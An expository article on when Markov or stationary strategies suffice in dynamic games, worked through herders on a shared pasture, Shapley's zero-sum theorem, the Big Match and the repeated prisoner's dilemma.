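# When Markov or stationary strategies are enough in dynamic games

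## Dynamic games, strategies and what a restriction can lose

A dynamic game models several decision makers who act repeatedly and whose actions change the situation they face later. Standard examples are fishing fleets that share a stock, firms that build capacity against one another, and countries that choose how much carbon to emit. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, described firms competing for a market, where the contest in one period depends on the previous contest and on what the firms did in it.

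Players in a dynamic game could let each decision depend on everything that has happened so far. Analysts usually let decisions depend on much less. In a fishery model, for example, a fleet responds to the size of the stock today but not to who overfished ten years ago. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) gives practical reasons for this restriction. It often reduces a large number of equilibria, leaves fewer parameters to estimate from data, and makes models easy to simulate. But it may also rule out the behaviour the economist wanted to explain, such as a threat that holds a cartel together. Whether the restriction does harm depends on the game and on what the analyst wants to preserve.

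### A game on a pasture

A finite discounted stochastic game has a finite set of players and a finite set of states. In each state every player has a finite set of actions. The state and the players' actions together fix a payoff for each player and the probability of each possible next state (the transition probabilities). The last ingredient is a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. In every period the players see the state, act simultaneously and collect their payoffs, and then chance selects the next state. If a player's payoff at date t is r(t), her payoff in the whole game is the expected value of

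r(1) + δ·r(2) + δ²·r(3) + …

Take two herders, Ada and Ben, who share a pasture that is either lush or bare. Each can graze it lightly or heavily. On a lush pasture they earn the following, with Ada's payoff first:

| | Ben grazes lightly | Ben grazes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Ada grazes lightly | 8, 8 | 0, 13 |
| Ada grazes heavily | 13, 0 | 6, 6 |

A lush pasture stays lush if both players graze lightly, and otherwise it is bare in the next period. On a bare pasture both players earn 0 whatever they do, and the pasture is lush again one period later. The discount factor is 1/2. All transition probabilities are 0 or 1, which keeps the sums short without loss of generality for what follows.

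The history at a given date is the list of all past states and actions together with the current state. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, defines strategies by how much of the history they use. A history-dependent strategy may use all of it, a Markov strategy uses only the current state and the date, and a stationary strategy uses only the current state. All three kinds may randomize, and the players' draws are independent given the history, a condition that will matter later.

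"Graze heavily whenever the pasture is lush" is a stationary strategy. "On a lush pasture, graze lightly at odd dates and heavily at even dates" is Markov but not stationary. "Graze a lush pasture lightly until someone grazes a lush pasture heavily, then graze heavily from then on" is a trigger strategy, which depends on the history.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating after any history. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every player uses a Markov strategy. Usage varies, and *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* uses the term only for equilibria in stationary strategies. In the pasture game, the state is part of the game's description. Maskin and Tirole proposed a general solution to the separate problem of deriving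 the state from the payoffs.

### Four claims

"Markov strategies are enough" can mean any of four things.

- (a) No profitable deviation escapes notice. If the players use Markov strategies and none can gain, at any date and state, by switching to another Markov strategy, then none can gain by switching to any strategy whatever.
- (b) At least one equilibrium survives: the game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies.
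- (c) Every equilibrium payoff survives. Whatever the players can earn in some subgame-perfect equilibrium, they can also earn in a Markov one. This is payoff preservation.
- (d) Every equilibrium distribution of play survives. For each subgame-perfect equilibrium there is a Markov one in which every combination of state and actions has the same probability at every date.

Claim (d) implies (c), because a discounted payoff depends on play only through those probabilities. Claim (c) implies (b) whenever the game has an equilibrium. Claim (a) does not imply (c), because memory can matter in a game even if a player never needs it against opponents without memory. Claims (a) and (b) are true in every finite discounted game, but (c) and (d) are false in the pasture example.

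### Why a Markov opponent leaves nothing to remember

Suppose Ben has settled on some Markov strategy. Average over his possible actions, and Ada's expected payoff this period and the odds of the next state depend on the date, the current state and her own action, and on nothing else. She therefore faces a Markov decision problem, which is a stochastic game with a single player. Write W(t, s) for the most she can expect from date t onwards in state s. It solves the Bellman equation

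W(t, s) = max over a of { r(t, s, a) + δ · Σ p(s′ | t, s, a) · W(t+1, s′) }

where r and p are the averaged payoff and transition probabilities, and the sum runs over next states s′. The equation has exactly one bounded solution: if two candidates for W differ by at most c, the right-hand sides they produce differ by at most δc, so two distinct solutions would have to be closer together than they are.

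Ada may now use any strategy, with unlimited memory. After every history, her expected payoff this period plus δ times the expected W of the next period is at most the current W, because W is a maximum. When we multiply each date's inequality by that date's discount factor and add them all up, each W on the left cancels against the W of the following date on the right. The leftover term shrinks to zero because W is bounded and the discount factor approaches zero at distant dates, so Ada's total expected discounted payoff cannot exceed W at the start. A Markov strategy that picks a maximizing action at each date and state turns every inequality into an equality, so it is a best reply after every history. If Ben's strategy is stationary, Ada's problem does not depend on the date, and she has a stationary best reply. Sorin uses this cancelling sum in *Discounted Stochastic Games* to prove that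 no player can gain by deviating from a stationary equilibrium to any other strategy.

Suppose Ben always grazes the pasture lightly. When it is lush, Ada can graze lightly, earn 8 and keep it lush, or graze heavily, earn 13 and wait out a bare period. Grazing lightly for ever earns her 8/(1 − 1/2) = 16. Grazing heavily whenever the pasture is lush earns her 13 every second period, which is worth 13/(1 − 1/4) = 17⅓. So she grazes heavily, and she could not earn more by also basing her choices on the past.

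If Ben always grazes a lush pasture heavily, light grazing earns Ada nothing and does not save the grass. She therefore grazes heavily too, earning 6/(1 − 1/4) = 8 starting from a lush pasture and half of that, 4, starting from a bare one. Each herder's heavy grazing is then a best reply to the other's among all strategies, so the pair is an equilibrium of the unrestricted game. This illustrates claim (a), that an equilibrium checked against simple deviations also holds against complicated ones.

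The argument requires Ben's strategy to be Markov too. Suppose he uses the trigger strategy instead. While nobody has grazed heavily, light grazing earns Ada 16. Heavy grazing earns her 13 at once, but leaves her on a bare pasture with Ben grazing heavily for ever. That is worth 4, or 2 after discounting, so her total is 15. On the same lush pasture, she should therefore graze lightly before the trigger has fired and heavily afterwards. She has to remember past play because Ben's actions depend on it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats such opponents as automata with finitely many internal conditions. Ada again faces a Markov decision problem, but each state now consists of the pasture's condition and whether Ben's trigger has fired. He also stresses that the opponent's strategy must stay fixed. A player whose opponents are still learning does not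 face a Markov decision problem in the original state.

The claim needs a separate proof in continuous time, because there are no successive periods to add up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives one for a model of competing firms.

### At least one equilibrium

Claim (b) for games with any number of players goes back to two short papers in the same 1964 volume of a Hiroshima journal. Fink first takes a stationary profile x and uses the Bellman equation, which has a unique solution, to find the most each player could earn from each state if everyone else kept to x. He then defines φ(x) as the set of all stationary profiles in which each player, in each state, randomizes only over actions that attain this maximum.

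The set φ(x) is never empty, and it is convex because a mixture of two randomizations over best actions is also a randomization over best actions. Because payoffs vary continuously with x, if a sequence of profiles and a sequence of best replies to them both converge, the limiting reply is a best reply to the limiting profile. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a profile x in φ(x), since φ has these properties on a compact convex set. In that profile, every player replies optimally to all the others in every state.

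Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, reached the same conclusion with a compact set of actions instead of a finite one, and with a positive chance in every period that the game stops, which has the same effect as discounting. Both papers defined equilibrium by comparing a stationary strategy only with other stationary strategies, so on their own they show that the restricted game has an equilibrium. Claim (a) implies that it is also an equilibrium of the full game. Neyman proves a version for players who weight future dates in any fixed way, not just geometrically. The equilibrium is then Markov, and its strategies may have to depend on the date. With infinitely many states, some games have no stationary equilibrium.

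In the pasture example, the fixed point is the one already found, in which both herders graze heavily. It is the only Markov perfect equilibrium, except that the herders' actions may differ on bare ground, where their choices make no difference. Ada would graze a lush pasture lightly only if the future gain made up for the payoff she gives up today, which is at least 5. She gains only if Ben also grazes lightly, and her gain is then half the difference between what a lush and a bare pasture will be worth to her in the next period. That difference would therefore have to be at least 10.

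A lush pasture next period is never worth enough more to Ada than a bare one to justify grazing lightly now. If L is the value to her of a lush pasture the period after next, a bare pasture next period is worth L/2. If Ben might graze lightly next period, he must think Ada might too, so light grazing is among her best actions then. It earns her at most 8 + L/2, so the difference between lush and bare is at most 8. If Ben is certain to graze heavily next period, Ada takes 6, sits out a bare period and returns to a lush pasture worth at most 17⅓, the most she can ever earn. L is at least 8, since she can secure that much by always grazing heavily, so the difference is at most 6 + 4⅓ − 4, which is less than 7. In every Markov perfect equilibrium, therefore, both herders graze a lush pasture heavily, and it is worth 8 to each.

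### One decision maker: copying a rule without its memory

With a single decision maker, memory is dispensable in a much stronger sense. *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (Derman and Strauch, 1966) showed that a Markov rule, which the paper calls "memoryless", can reproduce the date-by-date behaviour of any rule, good or bad. Given a fixed initial state and any history-dependent rule R, the Markov rule R₀ takes action a in state s at date t with the probability that R takes a at date t, conditional on the state at date t being s. If R never reaches s at date t, R₀ may take any action there.

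The proof that R₀ matches R is by induction on the date. At the first date, the state is given and the action probabilities agree by construction. Suppose that at date t − 1 every pair of state and action has the same probability under both rules. The probability of the next state depends only on that pair, so each state has the same probability under both rules at date t. Multiplying by the action probabilities, which are the same in R₀ as in R by construction, shows that every pair of state and action also has the same probability at date t.

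To see it on the pasture, let Ben graze lightly for ever, so that Ada is the only one with a decision to make. The pasture starts lush. Ada tosses a coin at date 1, grazes lightly or heavily according to the toss, and makes the same choice again every time the pasture is lush. If she drew "lightly", the pasture is always lush. If she drew "heavily", it is lush at odd dates and bare at even ones. An observer who knew only the date and the state would see this:

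| | Chance that the pasture is lush | Chance that Ada grazes lightly, if it is lush |
|---|---|---|
| Odd dates | 1 | 1/2 |
| Even dates | 1/2 | 1 |

The right-hand column shows the Derman and Strauch copy, in which Ada tosses a fresh coin at every odd date and grazes lightly at every even date if the pasture is lush. It earns an average of 10½ at odd dates and 4 at even ones, for a total of (10½ + 2)/(1 − 1/4) = 16⅔. Her original rule earned 16 or 17⅓ with equal chances, which also averages 16⅔.

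The copy does not reproduce the probabilities of whole paths. Under the original rule Ada never grazes lightly at date 1 and heavily at date 3, while under the copy she does so a quarter of the time. This difference would change a payoff that rewarded consistency across dates, but it does not change one that is a sum of payoffs at each date.

Ada's rule amounts to tossing a coin before play begins to choose between two stationary rules. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, showed that for a single decision maker, any initial randomization over rules can be replaced by one rule that gives the process the same probabilities.

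A stationary rule cannot copy Ada's rule date by date, because the chance of light grazing on a lush pasture moves between 1/2 and 1. With discounting, it can still match the totals. Under Ada's rule, the discounted number of periods in which she grazes a lush pasture lightly is 1, and for heavy grazing it is 2/3. A stationary rule that grazes lightly with probability 3/5 reproduces both totals and earns the same 16⅔. This kind of matching can fail for long-run averages. Derman and Strauch were interested in problems with constraints on how often each state and action occurs in the long run, and they recalled examples in which unrestricted rules reach frequencies that no stationary rule reaches. Their Markov copy, which may use the date, reaches all the frequencies that unrestricted rules reach.

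### Why copying fails with two players

Copying each player's strategy in this way does not turn every equilibrium into a Markov equilibrium with the same payoffs. In the pasture example, the method fails at two points.

Suppose both herders use the trigger strategy, starting from a lush pasture. By the earlier calculations, this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because light grazing earns 16, a deviation earns 15, and heavy grazing by both is itself an equilibrium once somebody has deviated. Both herders graze lightly at every date along the path of play, so the copy of each strategy is "graze a lush pasture lightly". The two copies reproduce this path, and each herder still earns 16. But the copies are not an equilibrium, because Ben no longer reacts if Ada deviates, so she can earn 17⅓ by grazing heavily.

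The copy contains only what happens with positive probability, and in this equilibrium the punishment never happens. A Markov strategy can't add the punishment back, because after a deviation the pasture is bare for one period and then lush again, and the strategy has to treat it like any other lush pasture at that date. The single decision maker lost nothing here because only the pasture responded to her, and it responds only to the current state and action. The herders do lose, since every Markov equilibrium gives a payoff of 8 rather than 16, so claim (c) is false.

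Correlation fails for a different reason, which does not involve incentives. Suppose the game starts on a bare pasture, where actions affect neither payoffs nor the grass. Each herder privately tosses a coin to decide whether to graze lightly or heavily. If their choices match, they follow the trigger strategy from date 2 on; otherwise, both graze every lush pasture heavily forever. Neither herder can change the odds of a match, because the other's coin keeps them even whatever she does. Since each branch is also an equilibrium from date 2, the whole arrangement is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Its expected value to each herder at date 2 is 12, halfway between 16 and 8.

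Given only the date and state, each herder grazes lightly at date 2 with probability 1/2. In the original equilibrium, both graze lightly half the time and both graze heavily the other half. If they instead use Markov strategies with the same probabilities at each date and state, they randomize independently, so each of the four combinations at date 2 has probability 1/4. The average payoff at date 2 falls from 7 to 6¾, and the chance of a lush pasture at date 3 falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Over all dates from date 2 onwards, each herder earns 10⅓ instead of 12.

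In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of distribution, an even mix of two matched pairs of actions, as an example of a correlated equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán explains the difference in programming terms, with players in a correlated equilibrium sharing one call to a random number generator and players in a Nash equilibrium each making a separate call. In the herders' equilibrium, the shared history serves the same purpose as the single call.

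The restriction can also remove correlation, and so change the distribution of play, without changing anyone's payoff. This is where (c) and (d) differ. Suppose the herders start on a bare pasture and always graze a lush one heavily. At date 1 each tosses a coin to choose between light and heavy grazing. At date 3, when the pasture is bare again, both repeat whatever Ada did at date 1. This is an equilibrium that gives each herder 4, the same payoff as the Markov equilibrium from a bare pasture. But their actions at date 3 always match and are light half the time, which no pair of independent draws can produce.

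A device that drew both herders' actions jointly, based only on the date and state, would restore the distribution. The Derman and Strauch proof still works if the pair of actions replaces the single action. But the device would have no record of who had overgrazed, so it could not replace the threat in the trigger strategies.

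## Two-player zero-sum games: Shapley's theorem and the Big Match

The herders lost half their payoff under Markov strategies because they needed a threat to protect a shared gain. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so there is no shared gain to protect. Shapley (1953) solved this case in *Stochastic Games*, the paper that founded the field. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit it with the first general dynamic model of a game.

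Shapley's model, set out in the lecture notes *Lecture 1*, has no discount factor, but the game stops after each period with probability at least s > 0. If no single payoff exceeds M in absolute value, the expected total is at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s. As in Takahashi's model, the chance of stopping has the same effect as discounting, so the argument below uses δ.

### Shapley's value equation

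A zero-sum game played once can be written as a table of what Ben pays Ada for each pair of actions. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite table has a value. Ada can randomize so that her expected payoff is at least the value whatever Ben does, and Ben can randomize so that her expected payoff is at most the value whatever she does.

Now let v(s) be what the stochastic game is worth to Ada from state s onwards. If the players knew the worth of every possible next state, the present period would be a single table, in which each entry is today's payoff plus δ times the expected worth of the next state. Shapley required v(s) to be the value of that table:

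v(s) = val over a, b of { r(s, a, b) + δ · Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) · v(s′) }

Here a and b are the two players' actions. This is the Bellman equation with "max" replaced by "val". There is one equation for each state, and v appears on both sides.

To see that the equations have exactly one solution, let Φ(f) be the result of putting a guess f about the worth of the states into the right-hand side. If every entry of a table changes by at most c, the value of the table changes by at most c, because each player can keep the old randomization and lose at most c. As in the Bellman equation, two guesses that differ by at most c produce entries that differ by at most δc. So Φ shrinks the distance between any two guesses by a factor of at least 1/δ, which makes it a contraction. If we apply Φ repeatedly, every starting guess converges to the same fixed point, v.

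To get a stationary strategy from the same tables, Ada inserts v, finds an optimal randomization for each state's table, and uses it whenever the game is in that state. After every history, however Ben chooses his action, her expected payoff this period plus δ times the expected v of the next state is at least v at the current state. Adding up these inequalities as in the Bellman argument shows that her expected discounted total is at least v at the starting state. Ben can hold her to v in the same way. Each player's stationary strategy is therefore optimal even against an opponent with unlimited memory.

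Sorin also gives a version for approximate play. If Ada's randomization falls short of the value by ε in every table, she loses at most ε/(1 − δ) in the whole game. This bound grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so small errors matter much more for very patient players.

### A game with two states

Suppose Ben hides a flock in a north or a south field and Ada searches one of them. The game has two states, open and closed, and the discount factor is 1/2. In the open state Ben pays Ada as follows:

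| | Ben hides north | Ben hides south |
|---|---|---|
| Ada searches north | 2, then closed | 0, stays open |
| Ada searches south | 0, stays open | 3, stays open |

In the closed state nobody pays anything, whatever the players do, and the game is open again one period later.

Write x for the worth of the open state. The closed state is worth x/2. In the open state's table, moving to the closed state adds x/4 to an entry and staying open adds x/2, so the entries are 2 + x/4 and x/2 in the top row, and x/2 and 3 + x/2 in the bottom row. Neither player can afford to be predictable here. The value of such a table is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, divided by the sum of the diagonal entries minus the sum of the other two. Setting this equal to x gives

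x² − 26x + 48 = 0

with roots 2 and 24. Ada can never earn more than 3 + 3/2 + 3/4 + … = 6, so the open state is worth 2 and the closed state 1.

With these numbers, the table has 2½ and 1 in the top row and 1 and 4 in the bottom row. Ada searches north with probability 2/3, which earns her (2/3)·2½ + (1/3)·1 = 2 if Ben hides north and (2/3)·1 + (1/3)·4 = 2 if he hides south. Ben also chooses north with probability 2/3. If the game lasted only one period, both would choose north with probability 3/5.

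Starting from a guess of zero, repeated use of Φ gives these approximations:

| Rounds | Open | Closed | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The largest error falls by at least half in each round, as the contraction argument implies for δ = 1/2. Each row also gives the value of the game if it ends after that many periods. When the last period is known, optimal play depends on how many periods remain, so optimal strategies are Markov but usually not stationary.

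### Why every equilibrium pays the value

Every equilibrium of a discounted zero-sum game gives Ada exactly v, however complicated the strategies. She could get at least v by switching to her optimal stationary strategy, and since she does not gain by switching, she must already be getting at least v. Ben could hold her to at most v by switching to his own optimal stationary strategy, and since he does not gain by switching either, she must be getting at most v. The stationary equilibrium also gives her v, so payoff preservation, claim (c), holds.

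In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the same reasoning applies after every history, so the continuation payoff is always the value of the current state. Trigger strategies therefore achieve nothing in a zero-sum game, because players cannot reward or punish past behaviour by changing the continuation payoff from a given state. The herders could do so on the lush pasture, where good behaviour could lead to a continuation worth 16 and bad behaviour to one worth 8.

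Equilibrium strategies can still depend on history where a player is indifferent. In the search game, both players must choose north with probability 2/3 whenever the game is open, because that is each player's only optimal randomization. But in the closed state their actions have no consequences, so both could repeat whatever Ada did at date 1. Independent draws cannot reproduce the resulting match between their actions, as on the bare pasture. Claim (d) is therefore false even in zero-sum games, although this dependence on history doesn't change anyone's payoff.

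### The Big Match

Suppose now that Ada cares about her average payoff over a very long game of unknown length. She wants one strategy that does well for every sufficiently long horizon. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) defines the uniform value as an amount that Ada can secure in this sense, and that Ben can hold her to, both up to any small error ε.

Blackwell proved in 1962 that a single decision maker needs no memory, because some stationary rule without randomization is optimal for every discount factor δ close enough to 1. There are finitely many such rules, and the payoff of each is a ratio of two polynomials in δ, so the ranking of any two can change only finitely many times as δ approaches 1. With two players, the optimal randomization may keep changing as δ approaches 1, and its limit may be useless.

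The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. In each period Ben picks 0 or 1 and Ada tries to predict his choice. She earns 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong, but the first time she predicts 1, the payoff of that period repeats for ever:

| | Ben picks 1 | Ben picks 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada predicts 1 | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |
| Ada predicts 0 | 0, play continues | 1, play continues |

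Ben can hold Ada to an average payoff of 1/2 by tossing a coin in every period. If she predicts 0, her expected payoff in that period is 1/2, and if she predicts 1, she is equally likely to get 1 forever or 0 forever.

With discounting, Ada can also secure 1/2. Multiplying total payoffs by 1 − δ turns them into weighted averages. If continuing is worth 1/2 and Ada predicts 1 with probability p, she expects p + (1 − p)·δ/2 when Ben picks 1 and (1 − p)(1 − δ/2) when he picks 0. Both equal 1/2 if p = (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For δ = 0.99, p is 1/101, and as δ approaches 1, p shrinks to 0. But if Ada never predicts 1, Ben can pick 1 in every period and she earns nothing.

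She can also secure 1/2 if she knows the horizon, by predicting 1 with probability 1/(k + 1) when k periods remain. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman show this in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, where the payoffs are −1 and 1, so the value is 0.

Without discounting or a known horizon, no stationary strategy guarantees Ada a long-run average above 0. As we have seen, if she never predicts 1, Ben can always pick 1, and she earns 0. If she predicts 1 with some fixed positive probability, Ben can always pick 0, and she earns 0 from the first time she predicts 1.

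Letting Ada use the date does not help. Her predictions still don't depend on Ben's past picks, so Ben can calculate in advance the probability that she first predicts 1 at each date. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so for any ε > 0 there is a date N after which the rest add up to less than ε. Ben picks 0 through date N and 1 afterward. If Ada first predicts 1 by date N, she earns 0 from then on. If she never predicts 1, she earns 0 in every period after N. She does well only if she first predicts 1 after N, which has probability below ε. Her long-run average is therefore at most about ε, although the value of the game is 1/2.

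This game does not have even an approximate equilibrium in Markov strategies. Against any Markov strategy of Ada's, Ben has a Markov reply that keeps her payoff close to 0. Against any Markov strategy of Ben's, Ada has a Markov reply that earns at least 1/2. If he ever picks 1 with probability at least 1/2, she predicts 1 at the first such date; otherwise she always predicts 0. In any pair of Markov strategies, at least one player can therefore do substantially better by switching to another Markov strategy, so claim (b) fails along with (c).

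The difficulty arises even with discounting if Ada is slightly unsure of δ. If she plays the strategy that is optimal for δ = 0.99, but her true discount factor is 0.999 and Ben always picks 0, her weighted average payoff is only 1/11. Neyman measures the distance between two ways of weighting the future by the largest difference in the value they give to one unit of payoff, over all ways of spreading that unit across dates. By this measure, the two discount factors are only 0.009 apart. He shows that every finite zero-sum game has strategies that remain nearly optimal under such small errors, but that in games like the Big Match these strategies must depend on history.

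### The strategy of Blackwell and Ferguson

In 1968 Blackwell and Ferguson found a way for Ada to secure almost 1/2. She keeps track of m, the number of times Ben has picked 0 minus the number of times he has picked 1, and fixes a whole number M at the start. As long as play continues, she predicts 1 with probability

1/(m + M + 1)²

With M = 9, Ada starts by predicting 1 with probability 1/100. The probability falls to 1/400 if Ben has picked 0 ten more times than 1, and rises to 1/25 if he has picked 1 five more times than 0. Once he has picked 1 nine more times than 0 (m = −9), she predicts 1 for certain. When Ben picks 0 often, Ada earns well and has little reason to risk ending the game. When he picks 1 often, she earns little, but a prediction of 1 is likely to be right.

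Renault proves that her expected average over T periods is at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T)

whatever Ben does. For M = 9 and T = 1,000 this is about 0.446, and larger values of M bring it as close to 1/2 as Ada likes in long enough games. While the game continues, Ben has seen nothing from Ada except predictions of 0, so it is enough to consider fixed sequences of picks.

We count the state of the game as worth 1 if Ada has correctly predicted 1, 0 if she has wrongly predicted 1, and 1/2 if play is still going on. The claim is that its expected worth at any date is at least g(M) = M/(2(M + 1)). If play continues, Ada's strategy is the same as if she were starting afresh with M + 1 after Ben picks 0, or with M − 1 after he picks 1. Suppose M = 9, so that g(9) = 9/20 = 0.45. If Ben picks 1, Ada has a 1/100 chance of winning for good and is otherwise guaranteed g(8) = 4/9, which gives 0.01 +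 0.99·(4/9) = 0.45. If he picks 0, she has a 1/100 chance of losing for good and is otherwise guaranteed g(10) = 5/11, which gives 0.99·(5/11) = 0.45. The same equality holds for every M ≥ 1, which is why the formula for her probability of predicting 1 has a square in it. The claim then follows by induction on the number of periods.

While play continues, Ada receives 1 when Ben picks 0 and nothing when he picks 1, rather than 1/2 every period. But m cannot fall below −M unless she predicts 1, so after t periods of continued play Ben has picked 0 at least (t − M)/2 times. Ada's total is therefore at most M/2 less than t/2. Averaged over T periods, this maximum shortfall gives the second term in the guarantee.

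Ben's earlier plan of picking 0 until Ada has almost stopped predicting 1, and then picking 1 forever, no longer works. As he keeps picking 1, m falls and Ada becomes more likely to predict 1 again, whereas a strategy based only on the date would not respond to his choices.

Ada has reason to care about Ben's past picks, even though the game ahead of her is the same after every one of them. Hansen and colleagues point out that the principle of ignoring sunk costs appears to rule out any use of the past. Neyman explains that a strategy has to do well for many ways of weighting the future at once. If past play has gone well under some of them, Ada can adjust her later play to do better under the others.

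### The theorem of Mertens and Neyman

In 1981 Mertens and Neyman proved that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has a uniform value. It equals both the limit of the discounted values, expressed as weighted averages, as δ approaches 1 and the limit of the average values of longer and longer finite games. The theorem requires both players to observe the state and past actions, so it does not cover games with hidden states. Undiscounted games with three or more players pose further problems.

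Bewley and Kohlberg had already shown in 1976 that the limits exist and agree. They used the fact that the conditions for optimal stationary play are polynomial inequalities to show that the discounted value can be written as a series in fractional powers of 1 − δ when δ is close to 1. In one of Renault's examples, the value is 1/(1 + √(1 − δ)), which is about 0.91 at δ = 0.99 and approaches 1 as δ does.

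In the strategy of Mertens and Neyman, Ada chooses a discount factor in each period and plays the stationary strategy that Shapley's equation gives for it. She bases the discount factor on a running score. After each period she adds the payoff she received, subtracts the value of the state she has reached, and adds a small bonus, but never lets the score drop below its starting level. The higher the score, the closer to 1 she sets her discount factor, so she plays patiently after good payoffs and puts more weight on the short run after bad ones. In the Big Match this means predicting 1 less often when Ben has been picking 0, as Blackwell and Ferguson also prescribed.

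The proof combines the value of the current state at Ada's current discount factor with a small correction that depends on this factor, and shows that the combination never falls in expectation. Ada therefore does not earn good payoffs now at the expense of ending up in bad states. Her score ensures that her average payoffs keep up with the value of the states she visits. This argument would fail under repeated changes to the discount factor if the discounted values varied too much near δ = 1, but Bewley and Kohlberg's series shows that their total variation there is finite.

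Players need no memory in some undiscounted games. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025) note in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* that stationary strategies are nearly optimal in games of perfect information, where players never move simultaneously, and in irreducible games, where play keeps returning to every state.

### How much memory is enough

In Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy, the difference m can take about 2t values by date t, so the memory required grows with the length of the game. Could Ada manage with a fixed, finite memory? She would have a finite set of memory states, update her state after each period, possibly at random, and base her action on it and perhaps on a clock that shows the date.

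A clock without memory is useless to Ada in the Big Match, as Ben's plan above shows, and so is a finite memory without a clock. Hansen and colleagues proved in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* (2023) that the two together are enough. For every ε > 0, Ada has a strategy with a clock and two memory states that comes within ε of the value in all sufficiently long games. She divides time into blocks that never get shorter but become negligibly short compared with the time already elapsed. Within each block she tests whether Ben is picking 1 too often. If he does so in a lasting share of the blocks, she eventually predicts 1, and her odds of being right are good whenever she makes that prediction.

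This works only if Ada updates her memory at random and keeps the result to herself. If the updates follow a fixed rule, Ben can work out her memory state from the play he has seen. Hansen and colleagues proved in 2025 that any finite memory that Ben can observe is worthless in the Big Match, even with a clock. Their proof extends Ben's plan against date-only strategies. He starts with the plan of always picking 0 and builds a series of further plans, each of which may switch his pick from 0 to 1 at some combinations of date and memory state. He makes the switches at dates so late that Ada is very unlikely to predict 1 at any of them. If a plan still gives Ada a noticeable payoff at some late date, the next plan switches his pick for another memory state at that date. Since there are finitely many memory states, only a few plans can be bad for Ben at any one late date. If he draws a plan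 at random from a long enough list, Ada's average is close to 0.

The 2025 paper also proves that in every finite zero-sum stochastic game, a player can come within any ε of the value using an observable memory that grows slowly. With high probability, the number of memory states grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of periods played. Earlier strategies for the general case needed a number of states proportional to the number of periods. The new strategy follows Mertens and Neyman but stores their score on a coarse scale, with each level a fixed percentage above the last. In each period the player moves the stored score up or down one level with a small probability, chosen so that the expected change matches the change in the exact score. The player needs no clock. The random updates are essential to this saving, since in the Big Match a fixed updating rule without a clock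 needs a number of memory states at least proportional to the number of periods to guarantee anything above 0.

A player who has a clock and can hide her memory from her opponent needs only finitely many memory states in any absorbing game, meaning a game in which all states but one are absorbing. As of 2025, it was still unknown whether this holds for every finite zero-sum stochastic game.

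## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, in theory and in the laboratory

Players of a zero-sum game cannot reward or punish each other for the past, but players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can. Ada and Ben each choose in every period whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ada cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ada defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

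Defecting earns Ada more today whatever Ben does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The payoffs never change, so the game has only one state.

Players have far more strategies when their actions can depend on history. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, puts the number for five rounds at over two billion. Ben's past actions can form 31 different records (one before round 1, two before round 2, and so on up to 16 before round 5), and choosing an action for each record gives 2³¹ strategies. Only 32 of these are Markov, with one choice for each round, and two are stationary.

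### Cooperation that depends on memory

If Ben uses a Markov strategy, his future actions depend only on the date. Ada can't change them by what she does today, so defecting earns her at least 1 more today without reducing her later payoffs. She therefore defects at every date, and so does Ben. Permanent defection is the only Markov equilibrium, whatever the discount factor, and it earns each player 1/(1 − δ). Renault and Ziliotto (2018) point out in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* that stationary equilibria of a game with one state yield only the Nash equilibrium payoffs of the game played once.

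Now suppose both players use a trigger strategy, cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for ever. If Ada defects, she gains 2 today but loses 2 in every later period, a loss with a present value of 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more. The threat is credible because permanent defection is an equilibrium. An analyst who counted last period's actions as part of the state could call this strategy Markov, but Maskin and Tirole's definition of the state excludes those actions.

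At δ = 1/2, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each player and permanent defection is worth 2. At δ = 0.9, they are worth 30 and 10. Under the Markov restriction, the players lose two thirds of what they could earn, and more patience doesn't reduce that share.

Memory is useful even to players who are too impatient to sustain mutual cooperation. Suppose that Ada cooperates and Ben defects in odd periods, that they swap roles in even periods, and that both defect forever if anyone breaks the schedule. The player whose turn it is to defect has no reason to deviate. The player whose turn it is to cooperate earns 0 now, 5 in the next period, 0 in the one after that, and so on, for a total of 5δ/(1 − δ²). Defecting instead would earn her 1/(1 − δ), so she keeps to the schedule if δ is at least 1/4. At δ = 1/3, the player who cooperates first earns about 1.9 and the other about 5.6, while permanent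 defection earns each of them 1.5. The players need to know only the period to follow the schedule, but they must remember whether anyone has broken it to carry out the threat.

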